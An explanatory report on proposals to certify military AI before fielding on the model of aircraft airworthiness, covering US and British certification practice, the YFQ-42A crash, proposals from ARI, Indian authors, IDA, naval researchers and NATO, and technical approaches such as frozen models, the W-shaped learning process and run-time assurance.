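# Certifying military AI before fielding on the model of aircraft airworthiness

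## How does military airworthiness certification work?

A US military aircraft ordinarily may not fly until someone other than its programme manager, the official who buys and delivers it, has judged it safe. Several authors want an independent body to approve each military AI system in the same way before anyone uses it in the field.

Airworthiness is the finding that an aircraft in a given configuration can fly safely within stated limits. The configuration is the exact build, including software, so a finding for one build does not automatically cover the next. The limits cover how, where and for how long crews may fly the aircraft, so it can be airworthy for one use but not for another.

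### From design to certificate

The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024), DoD Instruction 5030.61, requires every air system that any part of the department owns, leases, operates, uses, designs or modifies to undergo an airworthiness assessment and to have an approval before flight. An air system includes the aircraft, its ground control station, its communications and any weapons. The Army, Navy and Air Force each run their own process under this policy. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024) sets out the Air Force's steps. It consists of a 2022 instruction (DAFI 62-601) with an April 2024 guidance memorandum at the front.

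The programme's chief engineer first writes a plan. The technical airworthiness authority, a senior engineer who judges the design separately from the programme, must approve it before the Air Force awards a contract. The chief engineer then draws up the certification basis, the agreed list of criteria, standards and methods of proof that the particular aircraft must satisfy. This list is based on the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), a handbook better known as MIL-HDBK-516C, which covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, fixed-wing and rotary. It groups the criteria by engineering discipline, including structures, propulsion, software, armaments and passenger safety.

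Tailoring the handbook means removing criteria that don't apply, such as those for passenger safety on an uncrewed fighter, and deciding how the programme will show that the aircraft meets the rest. For a wing, the criterion might be that the structure survives the heaviest load it will meet. The standard would set a margin above that load, and the method of compliance would be a ground test in which engineers bend the wing until it carries the load plus the margin. The technical airworthiness authority approves the tailored list of criteria, standards and methods, along with any later revision, which makes it hard for a programme to drop a test it is about to fail.

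A new edition, MIL-HDBK-516D, came out on 29 May 2026, as the consultancy Dayton Aerospace reported in *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026). It separates the proofs a programme needs before test flying from those it needs before operations. In *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), the firm forecast that existing contracts would stay on the old edition, so engineers will probably work with both for some years.

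Nobody can test every path through a large program, so software needs a different sort of proof from a wing. Aviation assigns each piece of software a design assurance level, from A to E, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop it according to the harm its failure could do. The level is not a measured failure rate. The best-known version of this scheme is in DO-178C, a civil standard that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and that military programmes often borrow. Software whose failure could bring down an aircraft gets level A, and its developers must meet 71 objectives. At level D, where a failure would have minor effects, they must meet 26, and at level E none. Much of the work is linking each requirement to the code that carries it out. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. *Using AI/Complex Functions to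 Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), from the USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness, gives separate advice on AI in safety-critical functions, those whose failure could kill people or destroy the aircraft.

The chief engineer then compiles the evidence into a compliance report that matches data to every criterion and shows where the design falls short. The technical airworthiness authority's own specialists review the report and record findings of compliance or non-compliance. They can propose operating limits, such as a lower top speed, to contain a hazard.

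Engineers grade the risk from any remaining shortfall by choosing a severity category for the mishap and a probability level for its occurrence, then finding where the two meet on a matrix. A U.S. Air Force airworthiness bulletin sets out this method. A mishap that would destroy the aircraft but almost never happen can fall in the same risk band as a milder one that happens now and then. For an uncrewed aircraft, engineers may leave out the danger to aircrew, but they still count the danger to people on the ground.

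The programme manager must then get an official of the right rank to accept the risk in writing before anyone is exposed to the hazard. For high risks on the largest programmes, that official is the service acquisition executive, the Air Force's chief buyer. The technical airworthiness authority must first coordinate on the assessment of any serious or high risk. Independent engineers thus assess how dangerous the aircraft is, while officials who want the aircraft decide whether to accept the risk. This division of labour matters for any copy of the system. The engineers have leverage because they issue the approval, which is the last step.

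The two main approvals are the Military Type Certificate and the Military Flight Release. A type certificate goes to a design that substantially complies with its certification basis. Serious or high risks count as evidence against granting one, though the technical airworthiness authority has discretion to grant it anyway. A flight release is temporary and goes to a design that carries more risk than a mature aircraft should, typically for flight tests. Operating limits go into the manuals that crews use. The programme manager also certifies that each airframe matches the approved design, and must immediately revoke that certificate or reduce the risk if the airframe becomes unsafe.

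Any later change to the aircraft's configuration, usage, service life or operating envelope (the conditions in which it is approved to fly) requires a review. The chief engineer assesses whether the change affects airworthiness, and the technical airworthiness authority must agree with the conclusion. This rule covers software updates and portable electronic devices that crews carry aboard.

When an airworthiness assessment cannot be completed in time, commanders may still fly the mission if they take practical measures to reduce the risk. A military regulator cannot always ground the aircraft as a civil regulator would, because keeping it on the ground can also lead to deaths.

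### Fewer signatures for high risks

The Air Force has been trying to speed up this process. Its guidance memorandum of 5 April 2024 cut the number of times a programme must stop for the acquisition chain to accept risk. Large programmes had needed several such acceptances during testing. Under the memorandum, the service acquisition executive would accept the design's inherent high risks once, before first flight, and the next formal acceptance would come with the type certificate. Between the two, the test organisation would manage the risks of testing. Airworthiness engineers would keep assessing the aircraft, but their work was "meant to inform, rather than interrupt, the test campaign". The programme office would still have to report any new high risk immediately, and the executive would review the high risks at least once a year.

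The Department of the Air Force expected the wider reform to cut the airworthiness office's workload by a fifth and the test centre's by a quarter. It also reported that software updates on the T-7A trainer were already moving 77 per cent faster under a related part of the scheme.

The 2022 text let the technical airworthiness authority alter the process "by exception", and warned that rushed timelines or limited data lead to an incomplete assessment, which may bring higher risk or special operating limits. In a smaller edit, the 2024 amendment kept this power but deleted the warning. The memorandum could remain in force for at most one year, but the department said it would rewrite the whole instruction to make the changes permanent, and it published a new edition on 30 June 2025. That September, the Air Force Test Center's *Airworthiness* (2025) extended delegation further by allowing the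 centre's own chief engineers to issue flight releases for modifications that meet every relevant criterion.

All of this leaves the independent judgement in place but reduces how often it delays a programme. It also shows that a mature certification system is under the same pressure for speed that a new one for AI would face from the start.

### The YFQ-42A crash

A recent accident shows how the process handles a fault. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter prototype, for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Under the programme, the Air Force plans to fly semi-autonomous drones beside a crewed fighter, whose pilot would direct them. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), released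 the same day, called the aircraft a "test platform" and announced a pause in flying.

The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident and traced it to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point about which it balances. Engineers changed the software. Chomsky's *General Atomics YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft returns to flight testing* (2026) reports that technical authorities then endorsed the change and cleared the aircraft to fly. Flights resumed on 20 May, the company told Defense One (2026), and General Atomics published *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) the next day. The episode lasted a little over six weeks.

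The autopilot probably had no learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Published accounts of the fault mention none. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), the company's president, David Alexander, blamed a new high-performance autopilot designed for this prototype. The "AI pilot" that decides on manoeuvres is separate software from other companies, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains. If the autopilot was conventional code, the quick recovery is a precedent only for software of that kind, in which investigators can find a wrong quantity and correct it.

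This was also a test aircraft, and test flying accepts more risk by design. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, told Breaking Defense that the response vindicated a policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" (*General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, 2026). Even so, General Atomics announced a production contract on 17 June, less than a month after flights resumed (McDonald, *USAF awards GA-ASI production contract for FQ-42A Dark Merlin*, 2026). Testing was still under way in December, when *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) described the aircraft launching a missile from its internal bay at a digital target.

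The drone's clearance to fly did not show whether it could fight. Other approvals cover that and further questions. Operational test and evaluation checks whether a system can do its military job under realistic combat conditions, and the USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness advises programmes to have a type certificate before the dedicated phase of this testing begins. Authority to operate is the cybersecurity approval that lets software run on a government network, but it does not show that the software works. In a weapons review, a state checks whether its forces can use a new weapon lawfully.

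### Two kinds of independence

In the United States, the officials who certify a military aircraft belong to the same service as the programme that buys it. Under the Department of the Air Force's policy directive *Airworthiness* (2025), the general who commands Air Force Materiel Command holds the airworthiness authority and appoints a subordinate technical airworthiness authority. The airworthiness office must be "sufficiently independent of acquisition program and operational influence". But the technical airworthiness authority is the director of engineering at the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which also houses the offices that buy aircraft. The engineers have a separate role and their own power to sign to protect them, but they do not have a separate institution.

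Britain once relied on similar arrangements, but changed them after a disaster. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the accident a pure technical failure in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

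The Nimrod's safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that an aircraft is safe for its use, should have revealed the dangerous layout earlier. The defence manufacturer BAE Systems and the ministry's own Nimrod project team drew it up, with the defence research company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called it "riddled with errors" and found that it missed the key dangers, in passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The inquiry also said the work became a "tick-box" exercise, a phrase quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

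Haddon-Cave traced the bad paperwork to pressure to cut costs. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent within five years, and *The Nimrod Review* links the reorganisations that followed to a "dilution of the airworthiness regime". Attention shifted from safety to business targets, and senior people stopped asking about safety. That could do harm without anyone ordering an engineer to pass an unsafe aircraft. QinetiQ's involvement also suggests that adding an independent adviser does not by itself solve the problem, because an outsider who goes along with the exercise gives false comfort.

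Haddon-Cave recommended a single airworthiness regulator for all three services. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) on 1 April 2010 as an "independent, autonomous regulatory body", a phrase quoted by the MAA External Audit Panel. The MAA regulates the design of military aircraft and how crews fly them, and it can enforce its rules. It is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, which is outside the chain of command, according to the government's *New Defence Safety Authority launched today*. The MAA reports to the Secretary of State for Defence through the Defence Safety Authority's director general. To fly its aircraft, a British programme must therefore satisfy a regulator that no service chief commands, although the regulator and the programme answer to the same minister.

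## Who proposes to certify military AI this way, and what would they certify?

An American advocacy group, an Indian air commodore, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, several US officers and NATO have suggested some form of certification for military AI. They agree that somebody should check a system before forces rely on it, but they propose very different certifiers, and some don't name one.

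### A certificate before deployment

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies on AI policy, makes the broadest proposal. In *The New Iron Triangle* (2026), it asks Congress to require AI systems to pass a reliability certification before the Pentagon deploys them. By reliability, ARI means testing and assurance that a system behaves as intended nearly all of the time. The title refers to an old project management rule that a programme can have at most two of speed, low cost and capability. ARI argues that AI is cheap enough by military standards for reliability to replace cost in the triangle. A year's service from a leading AI lab costs the Pentagon nearly $200 million, while a single F-35 fighter costs more than $100 million.

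ARI bases its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. This is a slightly odd choice, because the armed services already certify their own aircraft, and their system is closer to what ARI wants. Unlike the FAA, the services may have to fight with the aircraft they ground. ARI also does not say who would do the certifying. Its phrase "vendor certification of AI reliability testing" could mean that an outside body certifies the vendor, or that the vendor vouches for its own tests. Only an outside check would resemble airworthiness certification. ARI also sets no pass mark and no rule for what happens when a supplier updates its model.

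ARI cites Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, to show that certification need not slow the Pentagon down. The unit put developers, security staff and IT operators in one team and delivered war-planning software within months. This is a good argument for testing early but a weaker one for an independent certifier, since airworthiness deliberately keeps the people who judge an aircraft apart from the people who deliver it. ARI also cites the Patriot missile batteries that fired on friendly forces. It blames operators who trusted the automation too much and lacked the tools and training to step in, but a certificate for the vendor's software would not have covered those operators.

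*Certification of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Virk and Virk, 2026) makes a narrower proposal, calling for India to create a Defence AI Aviation Certification Authority. The Centre for Military Airworthiness and Certification and the Directorate General of Aeronautical Quality Assurance already safeguard Indian military aircraft through design approvals, production oversight and flight clearance, but no Indian military authority certifies AI.

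The new authority would write airworthiness standards for AI and oversee its use in military drones and across the Indian Air Force, the government's weapons research organisation (DRDO) and the aircraft maker Hindustan Aeronautics. Virk and Virk set out a phased roadmap to 2035, with compliance templates and performance indicators. They also criticise guidelines that DRDO presented in 2025. The guidelines are not public, but Virk and Virk gather from open sources that they cover software modules instead of the whole system, concentrate on initial checks and keep verification in-house. This criticism suggests that the new authority would examine whole systems, keep monitoring them and submit to independent audit.

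Most of the standards already exist. DO-178C would be the baseline, with companion documents on software tools and cybersecurity. For learned components, Virk and Virk suggest AMLAS, a six-step method from the University of York for building a safety case around a machine-learning model. The Nimrod inquiry showed that a safety case has little value unless someone examines it critically.

Virk and Virk also expect military aviation to use AI to plan missions and analyse surveillance. The aviation standards help less with these uses, because an engineer can follow DO-178C perfectly and still not know whether a program has identified the right building.

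### Licences that widen with evidence

In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) doubts that a round of tests before fielding can show that an autonomous system is dependable. Tate works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did the research for the Pentagon. An autonomous system interprets sensor data, models its surroundings, weighs its goals and chooses an action, and it may keep changing its own logic after fielding. Testers cannot put it through every decision it could face. An enemy can jam it, feed it false inputs, hijack it or attack it physically, and a complicated environment can cause some of the same failures without an enemy.

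Tate's alternative is evidence-based licensure. A certifying authority permits the system to operate within limits identified by testing, and can widen those limits as evidence of dependable behaviour accumulates. A supply vehicle might start on mapped roads in daylight and earn permission for night driving later. Some licences would cover only a particular combination of human and machine, because neither is dependable alone. Such a licence could have addressed the Patriot operators' lack of training. Tate compares licensure with driving, where a car's roadworthiness certificate does not cover off-road military use and a car licence does not entitle its holder to ride a motorcycle.

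The evidence has to include the system's reasons as well as its results. A vehicle that hits a tree may have failed to see it, failed to recognise it, failed to understand that trees are solid, planned a bad path, or hit the tree on purpose to avoid something worse. Each explanation predicts different behaviour next time. Tate therefore wants instruments that record the system's internal workings, so that certifiers can trust it in untested situations because it is "consistently acting for the right reasons". Much of the proposal depends on this, because testers who can see only results have little basis for extending a licence beyond the conditions they tried.

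*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) suggests formal methods as one source of evidence for a licence. These mathematical techniques examine all the possible states of a program, whereas testing samples only a few. A proof usually rests on preconditions, which can become restrictions in the licence. For example, if a proof holds only in light winds, the licence would forbid flight in strong winds. The study also warns that a system that keeps learning is unlikely to have the same performance and limitations as when it was first certified, so it would need continuous certification.

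As for who would issue the licences, Tate observes that existing military safety boards, such as the Joint Weapon and Laser Safety Working Group, already act much like certifying bodies. Their work is poorly connected to development and other testing, and Tate would remove the divisions between engineering, the various kinds of testing and reassessment after fielding. That would give certifiers more evidence, but it could also make them dependent on the programme's engineers. Airworthiness certification reduces this danger by fixing the certification basis in advance.

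Flight testers already have a method for widening limits step by step. Michael O'Connor, a Space Force major and former Air Force flight test engineer, describes it in a December 2023 article. O’Connor, in *The Right Stuff for AI*, draws three lessons from flight testing:

- Standards should cover the human operator as well as the machine. The Pentagon's standard for flying qualities specifies how an aircraft should behave with a pilot at the controls.
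- Testers should set realistic tasks and examine how systems interact, because ideal conditions hide faults.
- Testers should begin where they have most confidence and expand the envelope gradually. A new aircraft taxis slowly, then fast, then makes a short flight around the airfield.

The third lesson is the hardest to transfer. Engineers know that higher speed puts more load on a wing, so they know which tests are harder. There is no comparable measure of difficulty for a program that recognises tanks, and a change that looks trivial to a person may make it fail. O'Connor acknowledges that an AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, that the system may misbehave inside it, and that continued learning may move its limits. O'Connor proposes to keep retesting those limits. The article concerns AI in general and names no military certifier, though it suggests that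 a public-private consortium could maintain the standards.

### Is AI more like an aircraft or a pilot?

The US Navy approves a flight in two parts. Engineers clear the aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it, and a commanding officer qualifies the pilot. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, calls clearing the aircraft an engineering process and qualifying the pilot largely a matter of trust in the pilot's judgement when something unusual happens. An autonomous aircraft needs that judgement too, and Costello, a naval officer writing an engineering doctorate, found no existing method for certifying it.

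Costello's dissertation tries to turn the pilot's role into engineering. It breaks a pilot's decisions into basic requirements, specifies an envelope within which software may act alone, and uses formal methods to check the specification. Costello also analysed flight tests of a system that lands a helicopter without a pilot's help. The system could land the helicopter under controlled conditions, but not in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement.

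Costello also studied failing sensors, running 729 simulations with different errors in a radar and an infrared sensor and measuring how far off the combined position estimate was. A certifier could use such results to set the point at which a system has too little information about its surroundings to make a decision.

*To Certify or Qualify AI*, a June 2025 slide deck by Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber, compares certifying an aircraft with qualifying a pilot. Engineers must test an aircraft in every environment where it might operate, and the certificate lasts as long as crews maintain the aircraft and nobody makes a major alteration. Examiners can test a pilot in only a sample of the infinite situations that might arise. They repeat the tests every year, partly because they have no objective way to tell whether a pilot has changed. Krueger, a former Black Hawk pilot, leaves open whether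 AI should be certified, qualified or approved through a hybrid of the two.

A hybrid of aircraft certification and pilot licensing seems right. AI resembles a pilot in the variety of situations it may face. But engineers can check whether a model's software has changed, and they have no such check for a person. A model that no longer learns therefore does not need an annual test to detect changes in the model itself, though it may need one because the enemy has changed.

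Mark Roboff took the comparison with pilots furthest in *How To Demonstrate AI System’s Safety*, an Aviation Week opinion piece about civil aviation from around 2020. At the time, he chaired SAE G-34, a committee that writes standards for AI in aviation. He argued that examiners rely on ground school and the check ride, a flight in which they watch the pilot perform, and don't need to read the pilot's neurons. Regulators could likewise ask whether a neural network's training data represents the real world, and whether the simulators and tests are demanding enough, without first deciphering the network.

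This conflicts with Tate's insistence on seeing a system's reasons. Roboff's approach is more practical, but a check ride works partly because the examiner can assume that a human pilot has years of ordinary experience and wants to survive. A pilot who lands safely in an empty field after an engine failure will also know not to choose a crowded playground, though nobody tests for it. A network's good result in one situation is weaker evidence of how it will perform in the next, and Costello's helicopter tests are an example.

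Copying widens the difference between a model and a pilot. Identical copies of a model share the same faults, so an enemy who finds a way to fool one can try it on all of them. A pilot's bad habit endangers only one aircraft at a time, and other pilots probably don't share it. Suspending a model could also ground a fleet rather than a single pilot, which would make commanders much more reluctant to accept the decision. But one examination covers every copy, and a simulator can run far more check rides than any person could take, so a model's examination can and should be much longer than a pilot's.

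### NATO's certification standard

NATO set itself a deadline for producing a certification standard. In its 2021 AI strategy, it adopted six principles for responsible use, including lawfulness, reliability and governability. In October 2022, defence ministers approved a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member country, to put the principles into practice.

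NATO's founding document for the board lists a responsible-AI certification standard as a key product. It was to be a "process standard", which governs how people develop and manage a system and need not set a level of performance. Project owners inside NATO would periodically assess their own work against the principles, and NATO bodies would ensure compliance with the standard. Member countries could use the board's tools if they wished. NATO also instructed the board not to create unnecessary barriers to rapid adoption. Even if finished as planned, the standard would have lacked the separate authority that makes airworthiness certification a real obstacle.

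Work began in February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected to finish by the end of the year. In late November a senior official still expected to meet that deadline, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023). In its annual report, NATO (2024) said only that the board had "worked on" standards, assessments and toolkits. In July 2024, NATO's revised AI strategy still listed best practices for certification as something to develop.

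Current practice looks more like a checklist. In autumn 2024, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI said the department had worked with NATO to develop a version of its own toolkit, an interactive online checklist. That version was not public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. The official hoped that allies with similar processes might eventually accept each other's certifications. That would save time, but a lax check in one country could then clear a system for use in several.

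In its annual report for 2025, NATO described a Responsible AI Assessment and Toolkit for its staff as a pilot project. It also reported buying Maven Smart System NATO, Palantir software that helps commanders analyse data and make decisions, but did not say whether the toolkit had played any part in the purchase. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, shows that work on the certification standard began but not that it finished. An internal version of the standard may exist. The board does exist, and a NATO range in Latvia began its first test campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026, so the alliance is at least building places to gather evidence.

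### Who could refuse approval?

The proposals differ in coverage, certifier, standard and the events that would reopen an approval.

| Proposal | Systems covered | Certifier | Standard | What reopens approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Military AI generally | Unspecified | Reliability, security and assurance benchmarks, not yet defined | Unspecified |
| Virk and Virk | AI in Indian military aviation | A new defence authority | Existing aviation standards plus AI methods | Continuous monitoring |
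| Tate | Autonomous military systems | A certifying authority, perhaps building on safety boards | Evidence of dependable behaviour and sound reasons | New evidence, including after fielding |
| Costello | Autonomous naval aircraft | Naval flight-clearance officials | A specification for each pilot task | A move outside the cleared envelope |
| O’Connor | AI generally | Unspecified | Shared standards suited to each use | Changes in the AI or its surroundings |
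| NATO | NATO's own AI projects | Project owners assess themselves | Six principles and a planned process standard | Periodic self-assessment |

The proposals give the least detail on refusing certification. ARI would make certification a condition of deployment, so a refusal should keep a system out of service, but ARI doesn't specify who could refuse or describe an appeal process. An Indian authority with the powers of the existing airworthiness bodies could presumably withhold flight clearance. NATO's self-assessment gives no outsider the power to refuse.

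Tate's licences let a certifier who doubts a system approve it for fewer tasks or only with trained operators, instead of rejecting it. A programme might accept a narrow licence more readily than a refusal, but it might then press for a wider one before there is evidence to support it. Neither ARI nor Tate provides for a commander who urgently needs an unapproved system, whereas military airworthiness has an exception for urgent missions. An AI certifier would need a similar exception, with a named official who must approve its use, or commanders would probably improvise one.

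## Can software that learns meet airworthiness criteria?

A learned component usually fails some of the software criteria for safety-critical functions on US military aircraft. The USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness told programmes this in October 2022, in advisory AA-22-02. The advisory does not forbid such components, but a programme that wants one in a safety-critical function may have to build a special architecture around it and agree tailored standards and methods of compliance. The centre did not specify the architecture or the criteria, and advised programmes to consult its specialists early.

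### Why the usual proofs fail

The software standard DO-178C relies on traceability. Suppose one requirement is that the software must sound a warning if the aircraft descends below a certain height with its wheels up. An engineer can point to the lines of code that do this and the tests that exercise them. The engineer can also start from any line and find the requirement that justifies it, which makes it easy to spot code that serves no requirement.

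A neural network has no such lines. Its behaviour, such as recognising a runway in fog, comes from its weights. These are numbers, often millions of them, that a training algorithm adjusts until the network's outputs fit the examples. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to trace weights to particular functions.

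Test coverage fails for a different reason. DO-178C requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests have run, because untested code may do something nobody intended. A network's code is mostly simple arithmetic, and nearly all of it runs on every input, so a developer learns almost nothing from full coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single random input achieved 100 per cent coverage.

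The Air Force advisory also describes learned components as non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, but this is often wrong for a finished network. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, notes in *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) that a network is likely to respond consistently once training ends. The difficulty is that a slightly different input may produce a drastically different response.

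### How much flying would be enough?

If engineers cannot trace a network's behaviour, they could try flying it until its record is convincing. Suppose it has the same independent chance *p* of failing in each hour. The chance of *n* hours without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. A record with no failures rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−*pn*) to 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on the hourly failure rate after *n* hours without a failure is about 3/*n*.

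Air forces commonly count serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Showing a failure rate no worse than 1 in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 100 aircraft flying non-stop for 125 days. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 474,000 hours. Civil aviation's usual target for failures that would destroy an airliner is 1 in a billion flight hours. Showing that rate would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop for about 342 years.

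Costello and Adams (2023) explain in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* that engineers set an acceptable probability of failure for hardware but judge software by its development process. A learned component is hard to certify this way because its developers cannot fully follow that process, and nobody can fly it for long enough for testing to compensate.

The calculation also assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same. Retraining changes the software, so strictly the count of test hours starts again. An enemy changes the conditions by looking for situations where the system fails, so a good peacetime record may be a poor guide to performance in war. A simulator can provide a billion test hours cheaply, but the bound then applies only to failures in the simulator.

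Military programmes have an option that civil ones lack. Costello and Adams note that a US defence official can accept the risk of software that falls short of the required rigour, whereas a civil regulator may refuse to certify it. This makes a learned component easier to approve without making it safer.

### Freezing the model and controlling its training

The simplest precaution is to stop the learning before certification. Developers train the network, fix its weights and put that version under the same change control as other software. The FAA calls this "learned" AI, as opposed to "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Learning AI may need new regulations, such as repeated certification, according to the FAA's 2024 roadmap, quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

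Freezing the weights keeps the test results valid, because the aircraft carries the same network that engineers tested. It doesn't make the weights easier to understand. A frozen model also cannot adjust when an enemy changes its camouflage or jamming, and each retrained version needs a new review.

The next step is to control how the model learns. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests at each level. European regulators and the international standards committee add a second V for learning, which makes a W. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the process. Developers first define what the learned component must do and in what conditions. They then collect data that represents those conditions and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.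 After training, they check the model against its requirements using data it has not seen. Finally, they move the model to the aircraft's computer, which is much less powerful than the machines used for training, and show that the model still performs as well.

This process links each requirement to data instead of code. If the requirements include landing in snow, an auditor can check that the data contains enough snowy runways. This is a reasonable substitute for a flight function because engineers can list most kinds of weather, but it would be much harder to list everything an enemy might do.

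The FAA instead worries that the process puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to measure the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. The FAA has the stronger argument, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But the FAA's measurements also depend on data that resembles real use.

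### What have the case studies shown?

Researchers began with functions that could do little harm. In 2022 Dmitriev and colleagues argued that a frozen network could meet every DO-178C objective at level D. They treated the trained network as a detailed specification from which programmers write code. Level D exempts developers from the objectives for such specifications, so they don't have to trace the weights. This leaves the traceability problem unsolved, and the exemption does not extend to level C.

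The following year Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, aimed for level C with a system that reads airport signs through a camera. The required level depends on how the aircraft uses the answer. Showing the sign to a pilot requires level D, braking automatically before a wrong turn requires level C, and taxiing without a pilot requires level B or A. They ran two different networks in parallel. Different people built the networks and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor passed on an answer only if both networks reported the same sign in roughly the same place. With this arrangement, each network needed only level D.

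Two networks are safer than one only if they tend to fail on different images, and a sign half covered by snow might cause both to fail. The researchers set the monitor's threshold for agreement about a sign's position so that the system would be available more than 95 per cent of the time. This was a sensible way to make the system usable, but it does not show how often both networks would be wrong about the same image, and all the images came from simulators.

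Later work has involved the FAA. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and classed it as level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved a document setting out how the company could show compliance. Collins had to describe the network, the conditions for its use, its training data and its test results.

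Work on Level A is still theoretical. In an FAA-sponsored study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) considered a hypothetical network that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They replaced DO-178C's list of objectives with a safety argument built on three claims: that the designers specified the right behaviour, that the product behaves as specified, and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm. They call the result a foundation that needs further work, and it is not FAA policy.

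In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied a network that distinguishes military from civilian vehicles for the crew of a reconnaissance aircraft. They classed it as level D because a failure would barely affect the flight, although they acknowledged that its output may influence tactical decisions. Noise in the images made the network less accurate, and users struggled to interpret its decisions in fast-changing scenes. Level D is correct for the danger to the aircraft, but the levels take no account of the people in a misidentified vehicle.

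### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also leave the network unexplained and limit what it can do. In run-time assurance, a simpler, verified monitor watches the learned component and switches to a safe fallback when a limit is about to be crossed. The version that Costello and Adams describe works like this:

1. The monitor checks that the sensor readings are within the expected range and are not changing implausibly fast.
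2. The learned component uses the readings to calculate an output, such as a command to turn.
3. The monitor compares the output with limits that engineers set in advance.
4. If the output is within the limits, it goes to the flight controls. If not, the monitor flags an error or substitutes a command that keeps the aircraft safe.

The monitor contains only conventional code, so engineers can certify it with DO-178C at the level the hazard requires. The safety case then rests mainly on the monitor, so the network behind it can be opaque.

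An automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground, for example, predicts the flight path, compares it with a map of the terrain, pulls up if the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, and then returns control to the pilot. It needs no information about why the pilot, human or artificial, was diving.

The Air Force has used a related arrangement on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI can fly. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, a safety trip system lets the test team update an AI pilot and fly the new version within hours without running into airworthiness problems. This is much faster than usual, because software changes normally need a review. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that the test pilots never had to use the safety switch during AI-controlled dogfights. This is encouraging about the AI, but it also means the dogfights did not test the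 switch.

The X-62A has also carried a run-time assurance product called Guardrails. Human pilots tried to exceed its limits on location, altitude and g-force, and failed. Their attempts are better evidence that it works than a flight in which nothing went wrong. A 2025 project then connected Guardrails to an AI pilot, at first only in simulation, according to Aerospace America.

Run-time assurance works much better for a requirement like "do not hit the ground" than for "identify the right target". The monitor can measure height without help from the network, engineers can specify the limit in advance, and pulling up is nearly always safe. To check a target, the monitor would have to determine whether the vehicle is really a tank, which no simple piece of code can do. A second network could check the first, but it would need certifying too. AIAA finds that methods for assuring control have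 advanced and that similar methods are still needed for perception.

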